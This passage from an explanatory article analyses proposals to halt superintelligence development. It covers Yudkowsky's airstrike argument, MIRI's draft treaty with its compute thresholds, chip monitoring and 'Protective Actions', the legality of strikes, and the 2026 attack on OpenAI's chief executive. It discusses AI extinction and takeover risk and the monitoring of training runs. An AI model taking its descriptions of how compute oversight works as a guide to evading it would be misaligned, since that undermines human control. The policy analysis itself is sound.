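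| 50% | 4 billion | Strike | Strike | Strike |

With these death tolls, a strike is better whenever the chance of extinction is more than a quarter of the chance of nuclear war. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent lowers that threshold further. So the proposal doesn't require anything like Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, as long as the risk of nuclear war is small.

But the number in the first column is the chance that one particular data center causes extinction, which is usually much lower than the chance that superintelligence would. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the intelligence about the building is right, a 5% chance that the project inside would reach superintelligence if nothing else stopped it first, and a 50% chance that the superintelligence would kill everyone. Multiplied together, these give a 1.75% chance of extinction, or 140 million expected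 deaths. A strike with a 5% chance of causing nuclear war is still slightly better, at 100 million expected deaths. But if half the time the builders would start again somewhere the coalition couldn't find, the strike prevents only 70 million expected deaths and is no longer worth the risk. So someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone could still oppose the strike.

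One critic of the essay put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane". At 20%, the simple calculation favors a strike unless nuclear war is more than 80% likely. The critic was thinking of American attacks on Chinese data centers, for which such a high risk of nuclear war is less far-fetched than for attacks on a small country. Yudkowsky's plan would have China help enforce the ban, and he has never suggested that the United States should bomb it today. But if China refused to join, his reasoning would apply to it as much as to North Korea.

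The calculation also assumes that the coalition is about to strike, but a threat may never lead to a strike. Suppose ten governments would each build a dangerous data center if nobody threatened them, and a threat stops nine. The coalition then prevents ten data centers with one strike. At a 5% chance of nuclear war, the threat is worth making if each data center carries more than about a 0.125% chance of extinction, compared with 1.25% for a single strike considered alone. Proponents therefore care a lot about declaring the threat in advance. But the one government that isn't deterred is likely to be the one most confident that it could survive a confrontation, so the chance of nuclear war in that case may be well above the average.

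### Mistakes and retaliation

Intelligence agencies would have to recognize a forbidden data center from outside the country that built it. That is harder than recognizing a uranium enrichment plant. The danger comes from the software, which satellites can't photograph, and the same chips can run a weather model, serve an existing chatbot, or train a new AI.

In the essay, Yudkowsky avoided part of this problem by making it an offense simply to have the cluster. Inspectors or spies would only have to find the chips, not prove what the owners meant to do with them. This reduces one kind of mistake but risks another. The coalition might destroy an innocent cluster whose owner had refused inspection, although Yudkowsky would say the owner knew the rule.

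The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove chemical and biological weapons, and a nuclear program, that turned out not to exist. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, which made him look guilty. A government might hide a data center for similar reasons, such as to protect military secrets or to avoid looking weak. It might also let its enemies believe it was close to superintelligence when it wasn't.

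Even a strike on the right target could escalate. North Korea could retaliate without nuclear weapons, because Seoul is within range of its artillery. The coalition would then have to decide whether to fight back, and each side might fear that the other was about to go further. Declaring the threat in advance makes the first strike predictable, but neither Yudkowsky's essay nor his follow-up explains how the coalition would keep the conflict from spreading beyond the one building it struck.

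The risk would be greatest if one of the enforcing powers broke the agreement. If the United States or China left the coalition and resumed training, no other member could bomb its data centers without fighting a superpower. The threat of bombing may well work against small countries, but between the two largest powers it is mainly another form of existing nuclear deterrence. The agreement would therefore depend much more on both powers continuing to fear superintelligence.

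### Article XII of the draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the last resort into Article XII of a draft agreement, which calls the measures "Protective Actions" and sets out rules for them (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The team acknowledges that similar agreements often leave such measures implicit, but it preferred to be explicit because it considers deterrence essential to the agreement, and because written rules can limit abuse.

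A member state may act when it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the draft's main prohibitions. The action must be necessary and proportionate. It might be a cyberattack to sabotage the project, the seizure of chips, or a military attack on hardware and the facilities that house it.

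Except in emergencies, the state has to try other methods first, including trade and financial sanctions, visa bans, and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. According to *Article I*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, non-members would also lose access to the AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence, so the coalition would normally have spent some time trying to deny them this hardware before anyone considered bombing it.

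A state that takes military action can't use the agreement as an excuse to take territory, change a government, or pursue wider military aims. It must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". As soon as security allows, it must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the activities and equipment it is attacking, and commits to stop under stated conditions. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the chips have been destroyed or verifiably surrendered, or when the state itself decides that the threat is over.

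Other members promise not to treat an action that meets these rules as aggression, and not to retaliate. A governing body called the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If the council finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can order closer monitoring of the state responsible, make that state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

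This is much more restrained than the *TIME* essay, and the trigger is narrower, since it requires evidence of what a cluster's owners are trying to do as well as the cluster itself. The article doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so governments negotiating the text would still have to decide whether the right to strike covers a country that has them.

The limits also depend heavily on the state acting. That state decides whether its evidence is credible and whether the situation is an emergency, and it can begin without anyone's permission. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so if either carried out a strike, it would sit on the body that judged whether the strike was justified. *Article XII*, an earlier wording on the website If Anyone Builds It, also required the council to report its findings to the Conference of the Parties. Scher and colleagues'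 version does not.

Article XI, on disputes, gives some protection to a government accused of cheating. If one member raises a concern about another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They shortened the deadline because AI advances quickly, and hoped that states would wait for a ruling before acting. But they concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

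In its 2026 summary of the draft, MIRI says that members wouldn't themselves have to enforce the prohibition against outsiders. They would only have to help with reasonable measures or stay out of the way. This makes membership easier to accept for a country that doesn't want to take part in air raids, but the threat is then only as reliable as the willingness of a few powerful members to carry it out.

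### Whether such a strike would be legal

Article XII appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves states' right to self-defense. Scher and colleagues argue that because superintelligence could threaten everyone very quickly, self-defense may require states to act before anyone has built it.

Enforcing a halt by military force would require a very broad reading of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but a company training an AI isn't attacking anybody, and its government may sincerely believe that the AI will be harmless. The harm would come later, by accident, and only if the coalition is right about the technology. Because Article 2(4) also covers threats, even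 announcing the policy could be unlawful.

The members can promise not to call one another's strikes aggression, but a country that never signed hasn't given up its right to object or to defend itself. Article XII also describes such a country as violating the agreement, which is odd because a country has no duties under a treaty it didn't join.

Osirak provides little legal support, because the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The other precedents that Scher and colleagues list are also better evidence of what states have done than of what the law permits. They include Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The list omits the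 2003 invasion of Iraq, the most obvious example of how such a policy can go wrong.

The Security Council offers a more secure legal route, because Chapter VII of the Charter lets it authorize military action against a threat to peace, even one that isn't yet an armed attack. If the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all feared superintelligence enough to support a halt, they could probably obtain a resolution authorizing force and wouldn't need to claim self-defense. But any of the five can veto a resolution, so this route would fail if one of them was building the data center or protecting the country that was.

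### Deterrence by sabotage

People who aren't calling for a halt have also proposed similar threats against data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. The sabotage would probably begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centers if those failed. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

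They were worried about loss of control, but their argument also applies to a government that isn't. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, stressed that superintelligence could "fundamentally alter global balances of power". A government that expects to control its own superintelligence still has reason to stop its enemy from getting one first. Deterrence by sabotage can therefore begin with ordinary rivalry, whereas Article XII needs a coalition whose members fear superintelligence even in their own hands.

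The weakness of sabotage is that nobody agrees in advance on what will provoke it. Under a halt, a government can read the limits on training and stay below them. Without an agreement, it must guess how large a training run its rival will tolerate, and its rival must guess what the run is for. Secret cyberattacks make the guessing harder. A developer may not know whether sabotage or its own mistake made a training run fail, and if it doesn't notice the attack, the attack can't deter it from trying again.

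Sabotage is also more likely to set the United States and China against each other, since each would be the main threat to the other's position. In the arrangement that MIRI wants, the two countries would be partners, and the targets would usually be weaker countries. And if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, preventing either side from pulling ahead isn't enough, because they could approach superintelligence together and both be destroyed by it.

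The two plans share some methods. Article XII lists cyber sabotage alongside military action, and a state that could corrupt a training run without killing anyone would have little reason to send aircraft.

### Saying it in public

Some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears wished he had left out the airstrikes. One, who favored a global limit on the size of training runs, would have made the same central request without the two passages that critics quoted most. Another expected people who worked on AI safety to lose credibility because of the essay, and AI companies to become less willing to listen to them. A third reader, however, had shown the essay to four friends with no connection to AI and found them open to its ideas, although one thought it overwrought.

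Yudkowsky answered that a writer who wants a law should be honest about what enforcing it involves. Governments jail people who break laws, and shoot some of those who try to escape. He said he had learned from George Orwell, who thought vague language helped governments win support for brutal policies, and from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who thought it undignified for citizens to pretend they were morally superior to the police who protected them. If people knew what enforcing his proposal would involve, they could argue that it wasn't worth doing.

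He also expected that if he said nothing, critics would assume he was too naive to realize that someone might have to enforce his treaty. And he wanted governments to understand that, unlike with some other agreements, members had to be willing to really enforce this one.

His argument about wars that begin through misunderstanding is good advice for a government that has decided to strike. It doesn't apply as well to a magazine essay, because no ban existed in 2023 and no country was going to bomb a data center to enforce one. His argument from honesty suits the essay better, because a reader who supported the moratorium without realizing that it might require force would have supported something different from what he was proposing.

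Readers remember a sentence about airstrikes more easily than the conditions attached to it. Yudkowsky blames people who misquoted him on purpose, and some probably did. But he was writing for a general magazine about an agreement that nobody had drafted, and he had no space to explain which steps would come first or who would review the decision. Article XII covers both, and he might have had an easier time if it had existed then.

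### The charge that the argument licenses private violence

Before anyone attacked an AI company's chief executive, critics argued that people who believed Yudkowsky should, by their own logic, be violent. Some said that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would already be trying to kill its developers, so people who made the claim must not believe it. Some said that these people would get somebody killed by persuading others that it was true. Some critics made both charges at once. In 2023 a commenter who favored nonviolence wrote that violence might be rational for someone who expected a sudden jump in AI's abilities very soon and thought doom was likely.

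According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), authorities allege that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive before dawn and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Court documents describe writing in which he opposed AI and discussed "our impending extinction".

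The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) dates the attack to 10 April 2026 and alleges that the man traveled from Texas to kill OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Local prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health.

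Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Thubron reported in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* that police arrested two people for negligently discharging a gun. That charge does not establish their motive.

Groups that warn about AI condemned the firebombing. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, as saying that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. PauseAI, a campaign group, said the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but one was ambiguous enough that someone flagged it.

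Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack. His main answer is that private violence wouldn't work, because other people would replace any executive or laboratory that somebody removed, and AI research would go on. He had made the same argument about companies that quit voluntarily. He asks critics to imagine reading that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters, and asks whether they would conclude that nobody would ever build a superintelligence.

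He chose this answer because a desperate person may be willing to give up every moral rule. He compares such a person to a parent whose child has cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the disease, however certain the parent is that the child will die, and the wickedness of the act doesn't make it more effective.

A commenter thought this example would not reach the people who most needed to hear it. Someone who attacks an AI executive believes the executive is helping to cause the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who tries to end cancer by bombing nuclear power plants. Another reader suggested the attacker might have meant to frighten other developers or to prove his own commitment. Some evidence supports the second motive, since he allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to ask others to commit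 crimes.

Yudkowsky replies that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for international rules rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to show how strongly they felt. They thought that many countries would otherwise acquire the bomb, which no attack on a mine owner could prevent.

He also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often than violent ones. One reader objected that the American Revolution succeeded, and argued that violent movements that win tend to rewrite history to hide what they did. A second reader, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones probably don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones probably do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. The first reader replied that hardly anyone would want to publish a study showing that violence works, so the research might be biased.

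The case for attacking AI executives still fails despite those doubts. A revolution can succeed by taking over one country, but stopping superintelligence means stopping it everywhere. Even a campaign that terrorized every AI company in California would leave laboratories running in other countries, and would probably make their governments more protective of them.

But his answer depends on a factual claim, and it would be weaker if AI progress relied on a few irreplaceable people or buildings, so his second answer matters too. He distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. A citizen who knows the law can obey it and be left alone, but can't learn the rules of every angry stranger. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear beyond the laws that would apply to everyone else.

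One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than chaotic revenge, but denied that force is always predictable when states use it and chaotic when private groups do. When the English Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s, it claimed to be defending established rules that the king was breaking. Governments can also use force arbitrarily, by making exceptions to their own laws.

This objection applies more to the airstrikes than to the firebomb. If the UN Charter forbids an attack on a non-member's data center, the coalition's use of force would be illegal, and Yudkowsky couldn't defend it just by saying that governments had ordered it. He could still say that the coalition had announced a clear rule, applied it to everyone, and given the builders time to comply. That would distinguish the airstrikes from throwing a firebomb at a house before dawn, but the difference depends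 on how the coalition behaves rather than on whether its members are states.

His argument about replacement also limits what governments may do. If destroying one laboratory is useless while the others keep running, then it is useless even for an air force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes the airstrike as a way to preserve a ban that is already working. His reasoning does not justify a government bombing a rival's data centers while it continues to build its own.

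Some opponents of AI regulation blame the warnings themselves, arguing that if enough people hear that AI will kill everyone, one of them will eventually act on it. Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to stay peaceful, and that society has reason to distrust a faction that seems to gain from violence. But he doesn't think public discussion of a serious danger should depend on how the least stable listener might react. He adds that some supporters of faster AI development taunted their opponents for not being violent, both before and after the attack. He takes the taunts as evidence that these supporters expected violence to help their own side.

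## What the draft international agreement would do

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to show how a coalition led by the United States and China could stop work toward superintelligence and check for cheating, while people kept using existing AI. One article allows military action as a last resort, and the other fourteen are meant to make it unnecessary.

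Under Article I, members promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. It is modeled on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the nuclear powers promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also cite a protocol against lasers designed to blind people as an example of governments acting early against a new weapon. They concede that it forbids using and transferring such lasers but not inventing or testing them, so it is a weak precedent for a ban on development.

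The draft agreement defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under Article II the coalition will presume that any developer who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, even if the developer only wants a better chatbot. The conditions for using force under Article XII are therefore broader than they first look, because proof of an oversized training run also counts as proof of intent.

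### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would set policy and the budget and approve surprise inspections, and it could admit other states later. It would act only by consensus, so either government could block any decision.

Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections, test new AIs and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and any Council member could veto its decisions.

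Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because those countries lead in AI development. In 2025, the researchers estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrict anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries therefore have to agree first and then bring in the others.

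The precedents for this arrangement are the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Their parties inspected each other directly, without an international agency. But those treaties mainly limited the weapons of the countries that ran them, whereas under this agreement two governments would make rules for everyone. Other members would have no vote on the Council, but they could recommend amendments, send a representative to the division that oversees research, and join some debates at the Council's invitation.

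Taiwan needs separate treatment because its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China doesn't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

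The Director-General can change the limits on training, clusters and research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it prevents members from relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. The rule also lets one government block the tightening of a limit that has become too loose.

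### How large a training run may be

The draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train an AI without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs permission, and inspectors watch the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, members forbid training altogether.
- Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

Post-training usually means the training a developer gives an AI after its first, largest run. Here it also includes any training of an AI that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those files, but they can forbid large changes to them.

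For a run in the middle band, the developer must report all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list that the Technical Body maintains. During the run, the body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

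The draft's other main limit is 16 H100-equivalents, the most computing hardware that anyone could keep in one place without supervision. An H100 can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each averages 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and the ban's threshold of 10^24 in nearly five years. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ban's threshold, and would take those 16 chips about a century.

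Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and they assume that a skilled team gets half of the 8-bit speed. The basement then reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which they call "somewhat impractical". Somebody with 160 hidden chips could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks, so the limit on training depends on finding hidden chips.

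The draft agreement limits the amount of computing used to train an AI, measured in FLOP. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, also using a measurable quantity as a stand-in for danger. The two countries ratified the treaty only in 1990, after years of argument about how to measure each other's explosions.

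The ceiling is below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because algorithms will probably improve before governments sign an agreement. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Their proposal looks mild by comparison, because owners of existing AIs above the ceiling could keep running them.

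### Finding the chips and watching them

Article V requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that members have declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Very few private individuals have that much computing power, and a few old game consoles would fall far below the threshold.

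Owners can't escape the rule by spreading out their chips, because chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be within the limit. A third server in the same building would make all 24 chips subject to inspection.

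Large data centers could normally stay in place under their current owners once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Small clusters would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers do. Members would update a register of their clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so owners could not report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

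The timetable is inconsistent. Article V gives members 120 days to find and gather all their covered clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues give a slower schedule, in which authorities register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered ones within two years. The slower schedule seems more realistic because most chips are in a small number of very large data centers. Authorities would have the great majority under supervision early and spend most of the two years looking for the rest.

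Several treaties provide precedents for this stage. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were and kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have mistaken them for space rockets. Scher and colleagues want to separate AI chips from other computers for the same reason, though they admit that the inconvenience may not be worth it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to declare their chemical weapons production plants, 97 in all, and open them to inspection.

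Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips, which inspectors would follow from the factory to a declared data center. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would have few places to watch because the supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the processors' finest features. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China has a smaller supply chain of its own.

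Members could normally buy chips from one another. The Council would have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment, because chips are useful for a few years but a factory could supply a country long after it left the coalition. Countries outside the coalition could normally buy neither. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year to stop members from stockpiling them before leaving.

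Scher and colleagues borrow the idea of monitoring factories from the INF Treaty, which let inspectors stay at the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years to weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. The proposed export rules resemble those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and of CoCom, which Western countries used to keep military and industrial technology from the Communist bloc during the Cold War.

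Once the chips are in declared sites, Article VII lets the coalition check how they are used. Training an AI on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than inference (running an existing AI) does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the cables between chips, so that a data center could run a chatbot for millions of people but could not efficiently train a new one. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The precedents are the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and START I's rule that each side share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

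Article VII does little to restrict how people use existing AIs. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, these didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if governments waited until AIs could do serious AI research, inspectors would have to examine what the AIs were working on as well as whether anybody was training a new one, which would make the agreement much more invasive than their draft.

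### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed limit on computing gradually stops working as researchers learn to train equally capable AIs with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7×10^22 in three years, which the 16 chips in the basement could manage in 67 days. After a little more than four years it would take 10^22, and anyone could train it without permission. GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing as the ban allows, but at the same rate of progress, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit in less than three years.

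The coalition could keep lowering the limit on training compute, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, and shrink the permitted cluster size too. Even so, Scher and colleagues think ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of normal progress. A comparable discovery could make the thresholds obsolete before the Council met to discuss it. Someone might also find an approach to AI that needs few chips, which would make monitoring data centers largely useless.

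Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train an AI across many scattered sites, or to evade the limits on FLOP
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The second item makes the rule on clusters harder to evade. If ten groups with 16 chips each could train one AI over ordinary internet connections, their 160 chips would reach the forbidden level in ten weeks, and no single site would look suspicious. The fourth item is included partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data center harder to find.

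A division of the Technical Body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Scientists could study a controlled topic under supervision. Members would have to prevent all work on a banned topic, and nobody could fund it, teach it or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Officials would often find that line hard to draw. The procedure that adjusts an AI's weights during training is much the same whatever the AI is for, so a chemist who improved it to predict how drugs behave might also make chatbots cheaper to train. Under Article IX, each country would set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries. The article doesn't specify what would happen to the chemist's project afterwards.

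Each country would also create an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and station auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, though some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Watching a few hundred people is an ordinary task for an intelligence service, but 70,000 would be much harder. The draft doesn't specify how many of these people the coalition would monitor.

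The main precedent for the research ban is an American law rather than a treaty. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone with no connection to the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same free speech question for a much larger field.

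A gentler precedent dates from 1994, when the United States and other countries set up a center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might need to offer them something similar.

They write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that they aren't excited about it, but their premises seem to require it. They want a halt that could last for decades, and without research restrictions the thresholds would delay a given level of ability by only a few years.

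### Disputes, amendments and leaving

If one member suspected another, it could demand an explanation and then ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's order, while officials watched it and searched anyone leaving. A country would face at most twenty such inspections a year.

The inspection procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft agreement, the Council must instead approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Xinjiang. Each could also veto rulings on disputes under Article XI, so the Council could hardly rule against either country. These procedures would therefore mainly constrain other countries.

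The two countries would monitor each other through their own spies and satellites, which Article X protects from interference, and through the Technical Body, which must give both of them everything it learns. Article X also offers asylum to whistleblowers and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak.

The Council could amend the agreement by consensus after sending the other members an explanation, but those members would not get a vote. Their main opportunity to object would be a review conference every three years, modeled on the NPT's five-yearly ones. Treaties commonly let technical staff adjust details, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but they much less often let two governments rewrite the obligations of all the others. A country such as India or France might well refuse to join without a seat on the Council.

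A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control agreements. It would have to give twelve months' notice, as under the Outer Space Treaty, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those twelve months, it would have to hand over or permanently disable all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, a requirement for which Scher and colleagues found no real precedent. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to Article XII as a non-member.

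These terms might deter a merely dissatisfied government, but one that wanted to leave to build a superintelligence would have little reason to spend a year dismantling its own data centers. North Korea left the NPT to build nuclear weapons and accepted years of sanctions as a result. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures against such a withdrawal, which they decided not to include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could make chips that stopped working unless several countries kept renewing their licenses. Or members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

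### Two other drafts

The November agreement was the second attempt by MIRI's technical team. Members of Congress and others had asked Yudkowsky and Soares what legislation would help, and the team answered with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website for the pair's 2025 book. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, had proposed a much shorter treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023).

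| | Compute-cap treaty, November 2023 | Draft treaty for the book, 2025 | Draft agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency that members would negotiate later | A council of 15 states, usually by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Supervision starts at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Ban starts at | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
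| Medium-sized runs | Each state regulates its own developers | Approval is automatic after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time | Inspectors from both countries approve in writing |
| Existing AIs above the ban | Nobody may keep or use them | People may use them, with limited post-training | People may use them, with limited post-training |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go to declared sites | The same, with a possible cap on yearly production |
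| Research | No restriction | Almost any improvement in frontier AI methods, and all approaches other than machine learning | Work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine the checks |

Miotti chose the same ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, but applied it to owning and using an AI as well as training one. Read literally, his treaty would have required members to switch off GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. It would also have explicitly banned human-level AI, for armies as well as companies.

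He recognized that better algorithms would make the ceiling too high, and asked members to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. But he didn't restrict research into better algorithms. His treaty also has no rule for moving chips into monitored sites. It has no article on the use of force, so members would report a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. The treaty would take effect after only two countries had ratified it, and a member could leave on six months' notice.

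In other respects, Miotti's proposal went further than MIRI did later. It would require members to rehearse stopping a dangerous training run, set up a hotline between their leaders, and work toward sharing the benefits of safe AI with the whole world. The November draft requires none of this, although MIRI recommends hotlines as an early step. Miotti's proposed agency would also do its own research on very powerful AI to learn how to control it, and could end the ban once it had compelling evidence that it had succeeded.

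The draft for the book is much closer to the November one, and MIRI reused many articles almost word for word. The biggest difference is who holds power. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have a conference, in which every member had one vote, and a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on the council, along with ten elected states. MIRI based this structure on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could veto one on its own territory.

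That is fairer to smaller countries, but it is harder to persuade the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, to accept it. MIRI had already mentioned starting with only those two in the notes to the book's draft, and the team adopted that alternative in November. The November version lets both governments see everything, whereas the agency in the earlier version would have kept the details of approved training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

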